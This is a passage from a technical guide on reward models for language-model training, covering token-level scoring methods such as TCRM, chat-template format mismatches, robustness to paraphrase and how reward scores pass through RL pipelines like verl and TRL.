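If the backbone represents `Sure` and `Yes` similarly, training on `Yes` also raises the score of `Sure`.

With longer responses, implicit reward models can do worse than chance, because making one wording more likely can make others with the same meaning less likely. Razin and colleagues trained ordinary and implicit reward models to prefer four responses that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both types ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the ordinary models were still perfect, but the implicit ones were right only about 2 percent of the time.

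The proof assumes a fixed backbone, but the experiments trained all the weights, including those of six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback. Ordinary reward models were usually more accurate than implicit ones on the original test set and on paraphrased or translated responses, though rewording lowered their accuracy too. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did as well or better.

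Razin and colleagues tested another explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They used the puzzle of finding a route through a graph that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit model recognised correct routes in 99.3 percent of test pairs but generated none.

### Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling

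Nikulkov's method, Temporally Coherent Reward Modeling (TCRM), keeps the scalar head and the preference pairs and trains the outputs at earlier tokens to predict the final score. Let $r_k$ be the output at response token $k$ and $r_K$ the final score. TCRM adds two penalties for each response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lookahead}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\big(r_k - \text{sg}[r_K]\big)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_{k-1} - \text{sg}[r_k]\big)^2.$$

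The symbol sg stands for stop-gradient, which treats the enclosed value as a constant. The penalty therefore moves the intermediate score towards its target without directly moving the target. The full loss adds 0.01 times the lookahead penalty and 0.1 times the smoothness penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss.

The lookahead penalty works because the mean minimises squared error. If half the responses with a given opening finish with a score of 3 and half with −1, the best prediction at that point is 1. In general, the best prediction is the conditional expectation, $E[r_K \mid x, y_{0..k}]$. The smoothness penalty reaches the same result by training each output to predict the next, with the final score as the last target.

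The same two losses train value functions in reinforcement learning. Training each prediction to match the final return is the Monte Carlo method, and training it to match the next prediction is temporal-difference learning. The only difference is that TCRM's target is the reward model's own final score on a fixed dataset.

The table shows percentage accuracy on held-out Skywork pairs at the final token and halfway through the response. ImplicitPRM uses the implicit reward from DPO. TC-λ, a method from text classification, trains each output towards a weighted mix of later outputs.

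| Starting model | Standard (final / halfway) | ImplicitPRM | TC-λ | TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9 / 48.0 | 78.2 / 73.6 | 84.0 / 52.6 | 84.2 / 63.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5 / 52.3 | 79.8 / 75.3 | 86.5 / 54.9 | 86.5 / 57.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3 / 50.4 | 83.3 / 78.0 | 89.7 / 64.5 | 89.7 / 78.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3 / 52.0 | 83.0 / 77.8 | 90.0 / 62.0 | 90.4 / 74.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2 / 60.1 | 83.4 / 79.7 | 92.5 / 86.3 | 93.6 / 88.7 |
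| Qwen3 32B | 93.5 / 60.1 | 82.6 / 78.3 | not reported | 93.6 / 88.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 / 51.1 | 84.4 / 79.8 | 92.3 / 71.7 | 92.5 / 84.7 |

TCRM makes halfway scores much more useful, and its final accuracy stays within 0.6 points of the standard model's. ImplicitPRM is accurate at the halfway point but loses 6 to 11 points at the end. The high halfway accuracy depends partly on the data. A TCRM model trained on Skywork pairs had a halfway accuracy of 84.6 percent on Skywork, 71.1 percent on UltraFeedback and 58.0 percent on Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs. Its final accuracy fell similarly, from 92.1 percent on Skywork to 75.4 and 62.6 percent on the other two.

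The penalties need small weights. With Llama 3.1 8B and only the lookahead penalty, raising its weight from 0.01 to 1 cut final accuracy from 92.7 to 72.8 percent. Nikulkov says that accuracy falls faster without the stop-gradient, but the paper's tables show the reverse. At a weight of 0.1, accuracy is 88.3 percent with the stop-gradient and 90.8 percent without it. The table labels may be swapped, so it is unclear whether the stop-gradient helps.

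TCRM's results on RewardBench 2 are also mixed. It scored higher than the standard model with Qwen3 8B (53.2 vs. 47.4), Qwen3 32B (74.4 vs. 73.4) and Llama 3.1 8B (68.1 vs. 67.3), but lower with Qwen3 14B (71.1 vs. 72.2).

For ProcessBench, Nikulkov trained a TCRM on mathematical solutions labelled only by whether the final answer was correct. A drop in score from one step to the next signals an error. The table gives F1 for models built on Llama 3.1 8B. "No reference" means the implicit reward omits the original model's probabilities, and ABC divides the final score among the tokens according to attention.

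| Method | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCRM, mathematical data | 68.9 | 47.7 | 34.8 | 28.3 | 44.9 |
| ImplicitPRM | 72.1 | 46.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 43.2 |
| ImplicitPRM, no reference | 57.7 | 42.6 | 34.1 | 36.7 | 42.8 |
| ABC | 38.5 | 29.3 | 16.0 | 15.1 | 24.7 |
| TCRM, Skywork data | 30.1 | 24.6 | 21.3 | 18.0 | 23.7 |

TCRM has the best average of the methods without step labels, but its lead is small. Nikulkov chose each method's error threshold on the GSM8K part, and over the other three parts ImplicitPRM without a reference averages 37.8 and TCRM 36.9. The comparison with ABC is more decisive because both methods used the same TCRM model, and its intermediate outputs located errors far better than its attention weights did. The last row shows that general preference data didn't teach the model to find mathematical errors.

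TCRM's intermediate scores are only approximately conditional expectations of the final score. If they were exact, the remaining change to the final score would be uncorrelated with the current score. Nikulkov found a positive correlation, so high intermediate scores tend to rise further, and the scores don't fully reflect the evidence available at that point. The error also stays above zero just before the end, because the end marker rules out any further mistake or correction and often makes the score jump.

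Even an exact expectation would predict how responses in the training data usually continue from that point, rather than measure the quality of the text so far. A poor opening could therefore score higher than a good one if responses that begin with the poor one usually end better.

### The reward model and the value function in PPO

A reward model and PPO's value function can have identical architectures, but the reward model scores the finished response, while the value function predicts, at each token, the reward the response will get if the current policy completes it. The reward model's training normally ends before PPO starts. The value function normally keeps training during PPO because the policy keeps changing. PPO subtracts the value function's prediction from the reward to get the advantage. If the value function predicts 1.5 at a token partway through a response and the reward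 model gives the finished response 2.0, the advantage at that token is 0.5, and PPO makes the token more likely.

Developers often initialise the value function from the reward model because its backbone already represents response quality and its head produces scores on the right scale. But a standard reward model is trained to produce those scores only at the final token. In Nikulkov's experiments, the value function took 20 to 30 steps to become accurate, and the policy trained on poor advantages in the meantime. Freezing the policy for the first 25 steps gave worse results overall. A TCRM starts with useful predictions at every token, and these include the prompt offset.

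Nikulkov also tested whether TCRM could replace the separate value function. One version used the frozen reward model as both the reward model and the value function, and another trained a small LoRA adapter on top of it. The policy and the reward model were both built on Llama 3.1 8B, and training ran on eight H100 GPUs.

| | Regular PPO | TCRM with LoRA | Frozen TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak GPU memory (GB) | 75.1 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
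| Time per training step (seconds) | 66.4 | 67.7 | 54.1 |
| Time to update the value function (seconds) | 12.4 | 13.0 | 0 |

The frozen and LoRA versions both reduced peak memory by 27 percent, but only the frozen one was faster, by 19 percent. The frozen version also drifted 26 percent less from the starting policy at a similar score from a separate reward model. In the direct comparison of response quality, Gemini 3 Pro chose the LoRA version's responses on 33.7 percent of 1,000 prompts and regular PPO's on 34.3 percent. The rest were ties or depended on the order in which the responses were shown. These results are consistent with equal quality, though a difference of about 5 points could go undetected in a sample of this size.

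Two settings probably helped the frozen version. First, Nikulkov applied the penalty for drifting from the starting policy as a separate loss. If it had been part of the reward, the value function would also have had to predict future penalties, which TCRM isn't trained to do. Second, the runs computed each advantage from the full final reward, not from later value predictions, so errors in the value function mostly add noise. The result may not carry over to settings that do use later predictions, where the same errors could push the policy in the wrong direction.

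### When the final token is enough

The plain final-token score is still better for best-of-n selection and for filtering finished responses. These uses need no intermediate scores, and TCRM doesn't reliably improve the final score. The plain score is also better for GRPO with one reward per response, which has no value function for TCRM to replace. General chat also rarely has an agreed way to divide a response into steps or label them as correct.

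Mean pooling's results on the hard part of RM-Bench make it worth trying for someone already training a new Qwen-based model, since the experiment takes little extra effort. It isn't a setting to change after a reward model has been trained.

Reading scores at other positions is worth the extra work when the application uses the intermediate scores. If checked step labels are available for mathematics, a process reward model is the strongest option for locating errors. If only final answers are available, TCRM and implicit rewards are both reasonable. TCRM has promising results for PPO with limited GPU memory, but a developer should first compare it with a separate value function in a short run with the intended settings.

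## What format mismatches do to the scores

A format mismatch changes the tokens a reward model receives without changing the conversation. The model still returns a score that looks normal, but whether that score is meaningful depends mostly on how the mismatch affects the last token, where the head computes the score.

Training fits the head to hidden states at one kind of token, such as Llama 3's end-of-turn marker. If a program leaves the marker out, the head instead scores the hidden state at the full stop after "It is blue". Pretraining shaped that state to predict what follows a finished sentence. The head still produces a score because the state has some component along the head's weight vector $w$, but preference training never trained that component to reflect quality.

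Some of what the backbone learned at the marker may carry over to the final full stop, since the same layers process every position and the full stop comes after the whole response, but a developer can't determine how much from the architecture alone.

A change near the start of the sequence, such as a missing start marker, leaves the right kind of token at the end, so it affects the score only through attention. The effect is probably smaller than that of a wrong final token, as long as the changed tokens carry little meaning. An unexpected system message could have a larger effect because it gives the model new instructions.

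### Shifts, compression and distortion

Let $h_i$ be the final hidden state for response $i$ in the training format and $h_i'$ the one in the wrong format. The score changes by

$$\delta_i = w \cdot (h_i' - h_i).$$

The consequences depend on how $\delta_i$ varies between responses. The table shows invented scores for three responses to one prompt.

| Response | Training format | Common shift | Compression | Distortion |
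|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.40 | −1.2 |
| B | 1.2 | −1.8 | 0.24 | −0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0.10 | −2.1 |
| **Ranking** | **A, B, C** | **A, B, C** | **A, B, C** | **B, A, C** |

If a format mismatch lowers every score by 3 points, best-of-n selection and pair accuracy don't change, just as with a prompt offset, but a filter that keeps responses scoring above 0 would now reject all three. The ranking can change if the mismatch affects only some responses. If only A lost its end marker, A would score −1.0 and B would still score 1.2, so B would rank above A.

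Compression divides every score by 5. The ranking stays the same, but the probability that A is preferred over B falls from 69 to 54 percent, and the drift penalty in policy training counts for five times as much relative to the reward.

Distortion changes the scores by different amounts, here −3.2, −2.0 and −2.6. The order of A and B flips when

$$\delta_B - \delta_A > r_A - r_B.$$

The left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the condition is met. It doesn't depend on the average change in score. Every score could fall by 50 points without causing a flip, and many flips could occur even if the average stayed the same.

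A missing end marker is likely to distort the scores somewhat because responses no longer all end with the same token. One answer may now end with a full stop and another with a closing bracket. If the head's outputs are 2 points too low at full stops and 3.5 points too low at closing brackets, an answer that ends with a bracket is marked down 1.5 points more than one that ends with a full stop.

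A format mismatch is most likely to flip the ranking of two responses when their scores are close. Suppose the changes in score are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $s$. A pair with a gap of $g$ then flips with probability $\Phi(-g/(s\sqrt{2}))$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $s = 0.5$, a pair 0.8 points apart flips 13 percent of the time and a pair 0.2 points apart flips 39 percent of the time. A benchmark of easy pairs can therefore miss ranking errors that appear in best-of-n selection, where the top candidates often have similar scores.

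### Removing the start and end markers

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski removed the start marker, the end marker or both from the inputs of seven reward models. They used the validation split of HelpSteer2, which has 519 prompts with two responses each. For each response, they measured how much the score dropped when they replaced its prompt with each of four others drawn at random.

When a response is scored under the wrong prompts, the drop in its score is measured in standard deviations of the scores that responses get under their own prompts. If that standard deviation is 5 points, a response that scores 10 under its own prompt and averages −5 under the wrong ones drops by 15 points, or 3 standard deviations. For a model that ignores the prompt, the average drop would be about 0.

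| Reward model | Normal format | No start marker | No end marker | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 2.77 | 2.79 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 2.22 | 2.03 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 3.64 | 3.77 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 3.25 | 3.21 | 0.28 | 0.58 |
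| DPA-Mistral-7B | 3.37 | 3.33 | 3.37 | 3.33 |

Without the end marker, four of the models lose more than 80 percent of their sensitivity to the prompt. Tulu loses about half of its sensitivity, though the drop is only 0.57 standard deviations. Of the six models that lose any, the Llama-based Skywork model keeps the most, at 62 percent.

These effects are large compared with others in the same data. In the normal format, rewording a prompt moves a response's score by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, and swapping in a prompt that asks for something related but different lowers it by 1.08 to 2.55. For all six affected models, swapping in a completely unrelated prompt without the end marker lowers the score less than swapping in a related one does in the normal format. For URM, the drop is 0.28 instead of 2.16.

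The format mismatch shrinks the part of the score that depends on how well the response fits its prompt. A shift common to all scores can't explain the result, because the measure compares two scores in the same format and a constant added to both cancels. Prompt offsets also roughly average out, because the wrong prompts come from the same set as the right ones.

Compression is harder to rule out. If the standard deviation comes from scores in the normal format, dividing all scores by 5 would also divide the drop by 5 without changing any ranking. But at least two models seem to have changed in other ways. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also report the share of score variance that lies between prompts, which neither a common shift nor compression can alter. Without the end marker, this share rose from 0.34 to 0.57 for URM and fell from 0.53 to 0.41 for the 8B Qwen-based Skywork model. It stayed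 at 0.45 for the Llama-based one.

URM's new value is close to the 0.59 it gets when one fixed instruction replaces every prompt. This would fit with URM having largely stopped using the prompt, although the other models don't show the same match.

### From prompt sensitivity to ranking

The ablation doesn't include ranking accuracy without the markers, and the score drop under a wrong prompt is a poor substitute for it. Both responses in a typical preference pair answer the question, so a model whose scores barely depend on the prompt can still rank the more accurate or better-written one higher.

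Other results from the same work confirm that the two measures can change separately. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on HelpSteer2 with different losses but the same format. Models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss had a drop of 2.00 and ranked 75 percent of held-out pairs correctly. Models trained by regression on the ratings had a larger drop, 2.75, but ranked almost as many pairs correctly (74 percent). At 0.6 billion parameters, the Bradley-Terry models again had the smaller drop (1.88 compared with 2.51) and the higher accuracy (73 compared with 69 percent).

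Very low sensitivity may go with low accuracy. Among the 0.6B models, those trained by regression on labels of 1 for chosen and 0 for rejected had a drop of only 0.71 and were the least accurate, at 65 percent. This is only weak evidence, because their low sensitivity came from training rather than from a missing marker.

The loss should matter most when the ranking depends on how well each response fits the prompt, for example when one response is fluent but answers a different question. It could also affect policy training. Under URM without its end marker, ignoring the question lowers a response's score by only 0.28 standard deviations on average, so a policy might learn to write pleasant text regardless of the question. None of these experiments tested this by training a policy with a mismatched reward model.

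### The case that mismatches are minor

Removing the start marker changed the drop by at most 0.12 standard deviations, and for ArmoRM the drop increased slightly. This result covers five models, because the two Qwen-based Skywork models use a tokenizer that has no start marker to remove. It is decent evidence that a missing start marker does little harm to prompt sensitivity.

Removing the end marker doesn't change DPA-Mistral's score because DPA has its own fixed string format, which doesn't include one. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski explain that only five of their six main models have an end marker, so DPA's unchanged score isn't evidence of robustness. In its normal format, DPA has a drop of 3.37, as large as those of most other models, so a reward model evidently doesn't need an end marker to take the prompt into account. The other models do badly without the marker because they lose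 a token they had in training.

The Llama-based Skywork model tolerated a missing end marker best, keeping 62 percent of its sensitivity. Tulu and URM also descend from Llama 3.1 8B but kept only 48 and 9 percent, so the model family doesn't determine the outcome. Differences in training could explain the gap. For instance, if the training code cut off the ends of long conversations, the head would have been trained on some sequences that end in ordinary tokens. The ablation doesn't identify the cause, and a developer can't predict from a model's name whether it will tolerate a missing marker.

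Removing both markers isn't always worse than removing the end marker alone. For ArmoRM, the drop is 0.68 without the end marker and 1.02 without either, and URM shows the same pattern. Once the last token is wrong, another change can move the scores in either direction. Fixing one of two formatting errors can therefore make a measure worse even when the fix is correct.

Numerical noise is far too small to explain these effects. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored three models on another type of GPU at higher precision, the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.9996 or more.

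On this evidence, the last token deserves most of a developer's attention. The ablation tested only missing markers, on one dataset. It didn't test a default system message, a duplicated assistant opening or a leftover generation prompt, and the small effect of omitting the start marker is weak evidence about their effects. A leftover generation prompt changes the end of the sequence, so it is closer to the harmful case.

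Some formatting errors remove content as well as markup, such as passing only the user's last message instead of the whole conversation. On 163 multi-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, this error changed the final response's score by an average of 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations across 17 models. Part of that change is legitimate, because a response can deserve a different score when the earlier turns are missing.

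### A case where the chat template hurts

Adding a chat template can also be a mistake. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) scores videos of robots by how likely it is that the robot has completed its task. It uses an existing video-language model without training it or adding a scalar head. The prompt contains the video, followed by a statement that the robot completes the task. It then asks whether the statement is true and ends with "The answer is:". The score is the log-probability of `True` as the next token.

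Chen and colleagues found that wrapping this prompt in a chat template can substantially reduce performance, so they leave the template out wherever the software allows. A likely reason is that `True` is the natural next word after "The answer is:". A chat template ends the user's message at that point and opens an assistant message, which could begin with many other words.

Gemini 2.5 Pro can't be run without chat formatting because its interface always adds it. Chen and colleagues measured how closely each model's scores rise with the order of the video frames in successful robot tasks, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. With scores taken from token probabilities, Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.874 without a template, while Gemini reached 0.430. With a rival method, in which the model writes out its progress estimates, Gemini reached 0.572 and Qwen 0.218. Gemini can evidently follow the videos,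 so something about the token-probability method suits it badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that the enforced formatting may be part of the reason, but the two models differ in too many ways to say how much it contributes.

This doesn't conflict with the marker ablation, because a trained scalar head needs the layout it had in training, while a token-probability score has no training layout and works best with whichever format makes the answer token a natural continuation. Chen and colleagues advise checking the prompt and tokenizer for each new model.

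### The wording of the instruction

Papers also use "template" to mean the wording that surrounds a test item in the user's message. Changing that wording changes the question, so a different score isn't necessarily an error.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found large effects of this kind when they turned datasets about ethics and social bias into preference pairs. In one dataset, each pair has two short scenarios, and the more pleasant one should score higher. In the first version, the user asked "Is the following situation pleasant for the person?" and the assistant answered with one of the scenarios. Five reward models got 42 to 59 percent of the pairs right, close to chance. In the second version, the user asked the assistant to describe a situation that a person would find pleasant, and accuracy on the same scenarios rose to between 69 and 79 percent.

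For judgments about everyday morality, the change was even larger. On properly matched pairs, accuracy ranged from 39 to 89 percent with the first wording and from 96 to almost 100 percent with the second. INF-ORM 70B rose from 39 percent to almost 100 percent.

In the first wording, the prompt was a yes-or-no question and the candidate responses were scenarios. Neither scenario answered the question, so the reward models had little basis for choosing between them. Ghazaryan and Dönmez conclude that the near-chance results reflect the format of the test and provide little evidence about ethical judgment.

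Some conclusions about bias also depended on the prompt's wording. In a dataset that pairs a stereotyped continuation of a text with an irrelevant sentence, InternLM2-7B scored the irrelevant sentence higher in 56 percent of pairs. Adding an instruction to continue the text reduced that to 13 percent, in line with the other four models.

Changing only the batch size, which should not affect decisions, flipped 0.2 to 4.3 percent of them in a comparison of stereotyped and other sentences, and 2 to 20 percent in a test where the two candidates differ only in a pronoun. Adding an instruction changed 9 to 32 percent of decisions on the pronoun test, so for some models the effect of the wording may be hard to separate from rounding. A format comparison needs a baseline that measures how often decisions flip on identical inputs, especially when the candidates are nearly identical.

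### Offsets tied to the type of request

In "prompt-template bias", the template is the form of a request, such as "Write a short story about" followed by a topic. A reward model may score all responses to one form of request higher than equally good responses to another. The 2025 method by Wang and colleagues, described earlier in connection with PPO, targets such offsets.

Prompt length gives a simple example of such an offset. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split 356 single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts at the median length and scored the responses with 17 models. Every model gave lower average scores on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human helpfulness ratings differed by 0.05, which is within the margin of error. A developer comparing two policies on prompts of different lengths could mistake this offset for a difference in quality.

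Such an offset no longer cancels between responses to the same prompt if the reward model infers the type of request partly from the response. For example, if poems get 2 extra points and the user asked for an essay, a candidate written as a poem could get part of that bonus and gain an advantage over the essays, even though it is the wrong kind of answer.

Both effects can occur even when training and scoring use exactly the same chat template, so they aren't format mismatches in the sense used so far, and checking the tokens won't reveal them.

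### Answer style and paraphrase

Reward models can also be sensitive to changes in the visible text that don't affect its meaning. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 such changes to pairs from RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. Some changes were small, such as adding spaces around punctuation or ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others were paraphrases, typing errors or deliberate distractions. In many cases, accuracy fell below the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

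In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always puts the final answer in a LaTeX box, and the incorrect one always puts it under a "# Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two styles without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell from over 95 percent to as low as 73 percent. The affected models had been getting some of their accuracy from the style of the answer. A more severe version of this problem occurs when different code formats the chosen and rejected responses.

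The changes also altered the models' ranking. The most accurate of the seven scalar models on the original pairs lost its lead after 18 of the 28 changes. Other changes hardly affected accuracy but moved the raw scores a lot, so checking accuracy alone can miss a shift in the scores.

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures confidence instead of accuracy. It tests how far a change lowers the Bradley-Terry probability that each model gives to the better response. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls, so an average fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives an effect size of 0.25. The table shows how many of 26 reward models, including some generative ones, lost a statistically significant amount of confidence on chat data.

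| Change | Applied to | Models affected (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks and other emphasis | Prompt | 2 |
| Spaces around punctuation | Prompt | 3 |
| Typing errors | Prompt | 11 |
| Irrelevant username | Prompt | 12 |
| Irrelevant web link | Prompt | 13 |
| Longer, more detailed version | Responses | 4 |
| Markdown structure | Responses | 9 |
| Translation with added length and structure | Responses | 11 |
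| Synonyms | Responses | 20 |
| Translation | Responses | 22 |

Zang and colleagues conclude that changes to the responses are riskier than changes to the prompt. The counts support this on average, but mostly because of synonyms and translation. An irrelevant web link in the prompt affected more models than Markdown in the responses did. Changing only the prompt's formatting had the least effect. This is consistent with the small effect of removing start markers, though the two studies measured different things.

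They also picked five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk, and used each to train one policy on ordinary chat data and another on data with such changes. GPT-5 then compared the two policies. The second policy tended to do worse against the first when the reward model was riskier, with a rank correlation of −0.881. That figure probably overstates the relationship for a typical set of models, because choosing from both ends of a scale tends to raise a correlation. The audit and the training also used the same chat data.

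### Training for consistent scores

Wu and colleagues propose a way to make reward models less sensitive to wording. They had Llama 3 70B Instruct write a paraphrase $\tilde{y}$ of each training response $y$ and added a penalty for scoring the two differently. With $s$ as the human rating, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x,y) - s\big)^2 + \alpha\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde{y})\big)^2.$$

They set $\alpha$ to 10. Suppose the rating is 3, the response scores 2.6 and its paraphrase scores 2.2. The first term is 0.16 and the penalty is 10 × 0.16 = 1.6, so training mostly pushes the two scores to agree. They compared this with adding the paraphrases to the training data with the same ratings, which would give a loss of 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80 in this example.

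The table shows accuracy in percent on the original pairs and on the changed ones, averaged over all the changes.

| RewardBench category | Standard (original / changed) | Added paraphrases | Consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 / 78.3 | 93.0 / 80.8 | 90.5 / 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6 / 54.1 | 67.5 / 54.6 | 66.4 / 57.7 |
| Safety | 84.6 / 75.3 | 79.8 / 72.6 | 78.9 / 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 86.6 / 65.9 | 85.2 / 67.0 | 84.9 / 69.1 |

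The penalty raised accuracy on changed pairs by 3 to 4 points in three categories, but lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points in all four. In Safety, the gap between original and changed pairs narrowed only because accuracy fell more on the original pairs than on the changed ones. Wu and colleagues point out that their training data, HelpSteer2, has no dedicated safety examples.

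Much of the improvement was on changes the model had never trained on. In Chat Hard, the accuracy lost to paraphrasing fell only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the average loss from the other changes fell from 17.1 to 8.9. The penalty may make the model rely less on surface details in general.

Wu and colleagues used the penalty with a regression loss, but it should also work with the Bradley-Terry loss, because it compares two scores for the same prompt and any prompt offset cancels. In principle, it could also compare two chat formats of one conversation instead of two wordings of one response. But using the training format is simpler for a developer who controls the scoring code, and it doesn't reduce accuracy.

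The more consistent reward model also led to better outputs. Wu and colleagues used it to pick the best of 64 responses and to choose responses for fine-tuning a policy. In both uses, Llama 3 70B Instruct, acting as judge, preferred the results to those from the standard reward model, with a win rate of up to 59 percent. Llama had also written the training paraphrases, so it may have favoured the new reward model somewhat.

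## Connecting the reward model to training and serving, and testing it

During policy training, one program usually generates the responses, another computes the updates, and a third may run the reward model on its own server. Each transfer between programs can change the tokens that reach the reward model or the score that comes back from it.

### From a Qwen policy to a Llama reward model

Suppose a Qwen2 policy answers the question about the color of the sky, and a reward model built on Llama 3 scores the answer. The two models have different vocabularies, so the same token number stands for different text in each. The program has to go back to text, rebuild the conversation and render it again:

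| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. The policy reads the prompt with the generation prompt on | 25 tokens, ending with opening marker, `assistant`, newline |
| 2. The policy writes its answer | `It`, `␣is`, `␣blue`, `.`, end marker |
| 3. The program records whether there is an end marker and keeps only the tokens before the first one | finished; `It`, `␣is`, `␣blue`, `.` |
| 4. It decodes those tokens | "It is blue." |
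| 5. It adds the text to the original list of messages | user message, assistant message |
| 6. It applies the Llama template with the generation prompt off | 21 tokens, ending with `.`, end-of-turn marker |
| 7. The reward model reads the score at index 20 | for example, 2.0 |
| 8. The trainer assigns the score to the last token the policy wrote | 2.0 at Qwen's end marker |

Step 5 needs the original messages, not a decoded prompt. Decoding Qwen's 25 prompt tokens and skipping the special ones removes the markers but leaves the role names and the default system message. If a program passes that text as the user's message, the reward model receives a user message with "system", "You are a helpful assistant." and "user" before the question, and "assistant" after it.

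If step 3 leaves Qwen's end marker in the text, the Llama tokenizer splits it into ordinary tokens because it has no entry for it. Every finished answer then ends with those leftover tokens, followed by Llama's own end-of-turn marker. Checking only the last token misses the mistake, because that token is still correct. Skipping special tokens during decoding removes the end marker, but markers for reasoning and tool calls can remain if Qwen's tokenizer doesn't register them as special.

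Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* points out that decoding tokens and encoding the text again doesn't always give back the same tokens. A policy could generate "blue" as `␣bl` and `ue`, although the tokenizer encodes the word as `␣blue`. The re-encoded tokens are usually fine for the reward model, because its training data was tokenized in the normal way. But the policy update has to use the exact tokens the policy generated, so the program should keep both sequences and use the re-encoded one only for scoring.

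That is why step 8 returns to a Qwen token. In PPO as Huang and colleagues implement it, the final token of the response receives the score, and the other tokens receive only the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. With one score per response, the reward model's tokens don't have to be matched to the policy's. They would have to be if the reward model scored every token or sentence, because its tokens may not end where the policy's do.

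### What verl and TRL do

In *Reward Loop*, Ding describes how verl, an open-source library for reinforcement learning with language models, scores a response. A worker passes the question and response through a preprocessing function and sends the result to the `classify` endpoint of a reward-model server. It then uses the last number in the `probs` field as the score. The guide doesn't include the preprocessing function's code, so a developer should print the function's output for one conversation and compare it with the training format.

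Taking the last number is correct for a reward model with one output, but if there are several, it selects only the last rating. If the model returns the five HelpSteer2 ratings in their usual order, from helpfulness to verbosity, this code would train the policy on verbosity alone.

Some agent trajectories in verl consist of several output sequences, and by default the reward model receives only the last one. A reward model trained to judge whole trajectories therefore needs custom code.

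TRL's GRPO trainer file, *grpo_trainer.py*, imports the sequence-classification class, a check for whether the data consist of messages, and a function that applies a chat template. Re-rendering requires all three, but the imports don't show which tokenizer and settings the trainer uses for the reward model. OpenRLHF and other libraries have their own code for this step, and any library can change its code between versions. Printing the tokens that reach the reward model is the only check that works for all of them.

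### Responses that never finished

Re-rendering can hide that a response is incomplete. Suppose a length limit cuts off the answer about the two medicines after "Yes, you can take both". Llama's template closes every assistant message, so the reward model receives what looks like a complete answer with no warning in it. If the program sends the policy's tokens directly instead, the sequence has no end marker, and the score comes from the word "both". Before decoding the tokens, the program therefore has to record whether the response finished.

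Huang and colleagues give every response without an end marker a fixed score of −1, which they call the "EOS trick" (EOS means end of sequence). They inferred it from a model that Stiennon and colleagues had released, whose summaries always ended with the marker and had fewer than 48 tokens. In their reconstruction, the policy always samples 48 tokens, even after writing an end marker. The program then replaces everything after the first end marker with padding and scores the result. The fixed score ensures that responses without a marker also have a defined reward, and it is meant to discourage the policy from running past the limit.

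But −1 is a penalty only if finished responses score higher. For one Reddit post, a 6.9B reward model scored three finished summaries: −3.42 for the fine-tuned starting policy's, −1.66 for the human-written reference, and 2.87 for the PPO policy's. The starting policy would have scored 2.42 points higher by running past the limit than by ending its summary.

Scores below −1 may not be rare. Huang and colleagues shift their scores so that the human references average 0, and the 6.9B models' scores have a standard deviation of 1.91 on validation data. If a policy's finished summaries had normally distributed scores with that mean and spread, 30 percent would score below −1. Their policies still learned to end their summaries. One likely reason is that fine-tuning had already taught the policy to stop, and PPO then raised the scores of most finished summaries well above −1.

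A fixed value also makes the prompt offset matter, although it normally leaves the best policy unchanged. With the substitution, and leaving aside the drift penalty, finishing pays only if

$$r(x,y) + c(x) > -1,$$

and the offset $c(x)$ is on one side only. If the finished answers to a prompt score between 0 and 2, an offset of −4 moves them to between −4 and −2. The best response to that prompt is then one that never ends.

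The same −1 becomes a harsher penalty as the policy improves. It is half a point below a finished response that scores −0.5, but almost 4 points below one that scores 2.87. In GRPO, this larger gap can obscure differences in quality between finished responses, because the algorithm usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Three finished responses with scores of 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2 have normalised advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. Adding an unfinished response at −1 changes these advantages to 0.52, 0.58 and 0.63. The gap between the best and worst finished responses shrinks from 2.45 to 0.11, so the update mostly trains the policy to finish its responses.

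If the substitute score is set relative to the finished responses to the same prompt, for example one point below the lowest score, it moves with the offset and always ranks last. The margin has to be chosen by experiment, and a group with no finished responses still needs a separate rule. Leaving unfinished responses out of the update avoids false rewards, but it does not train the policy to finish within the limit. Penalising unfinished responses also favours short ones, so if good answers often exceed the limit, it is better to raise the limit before adding a penalty.

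### The number a server returns

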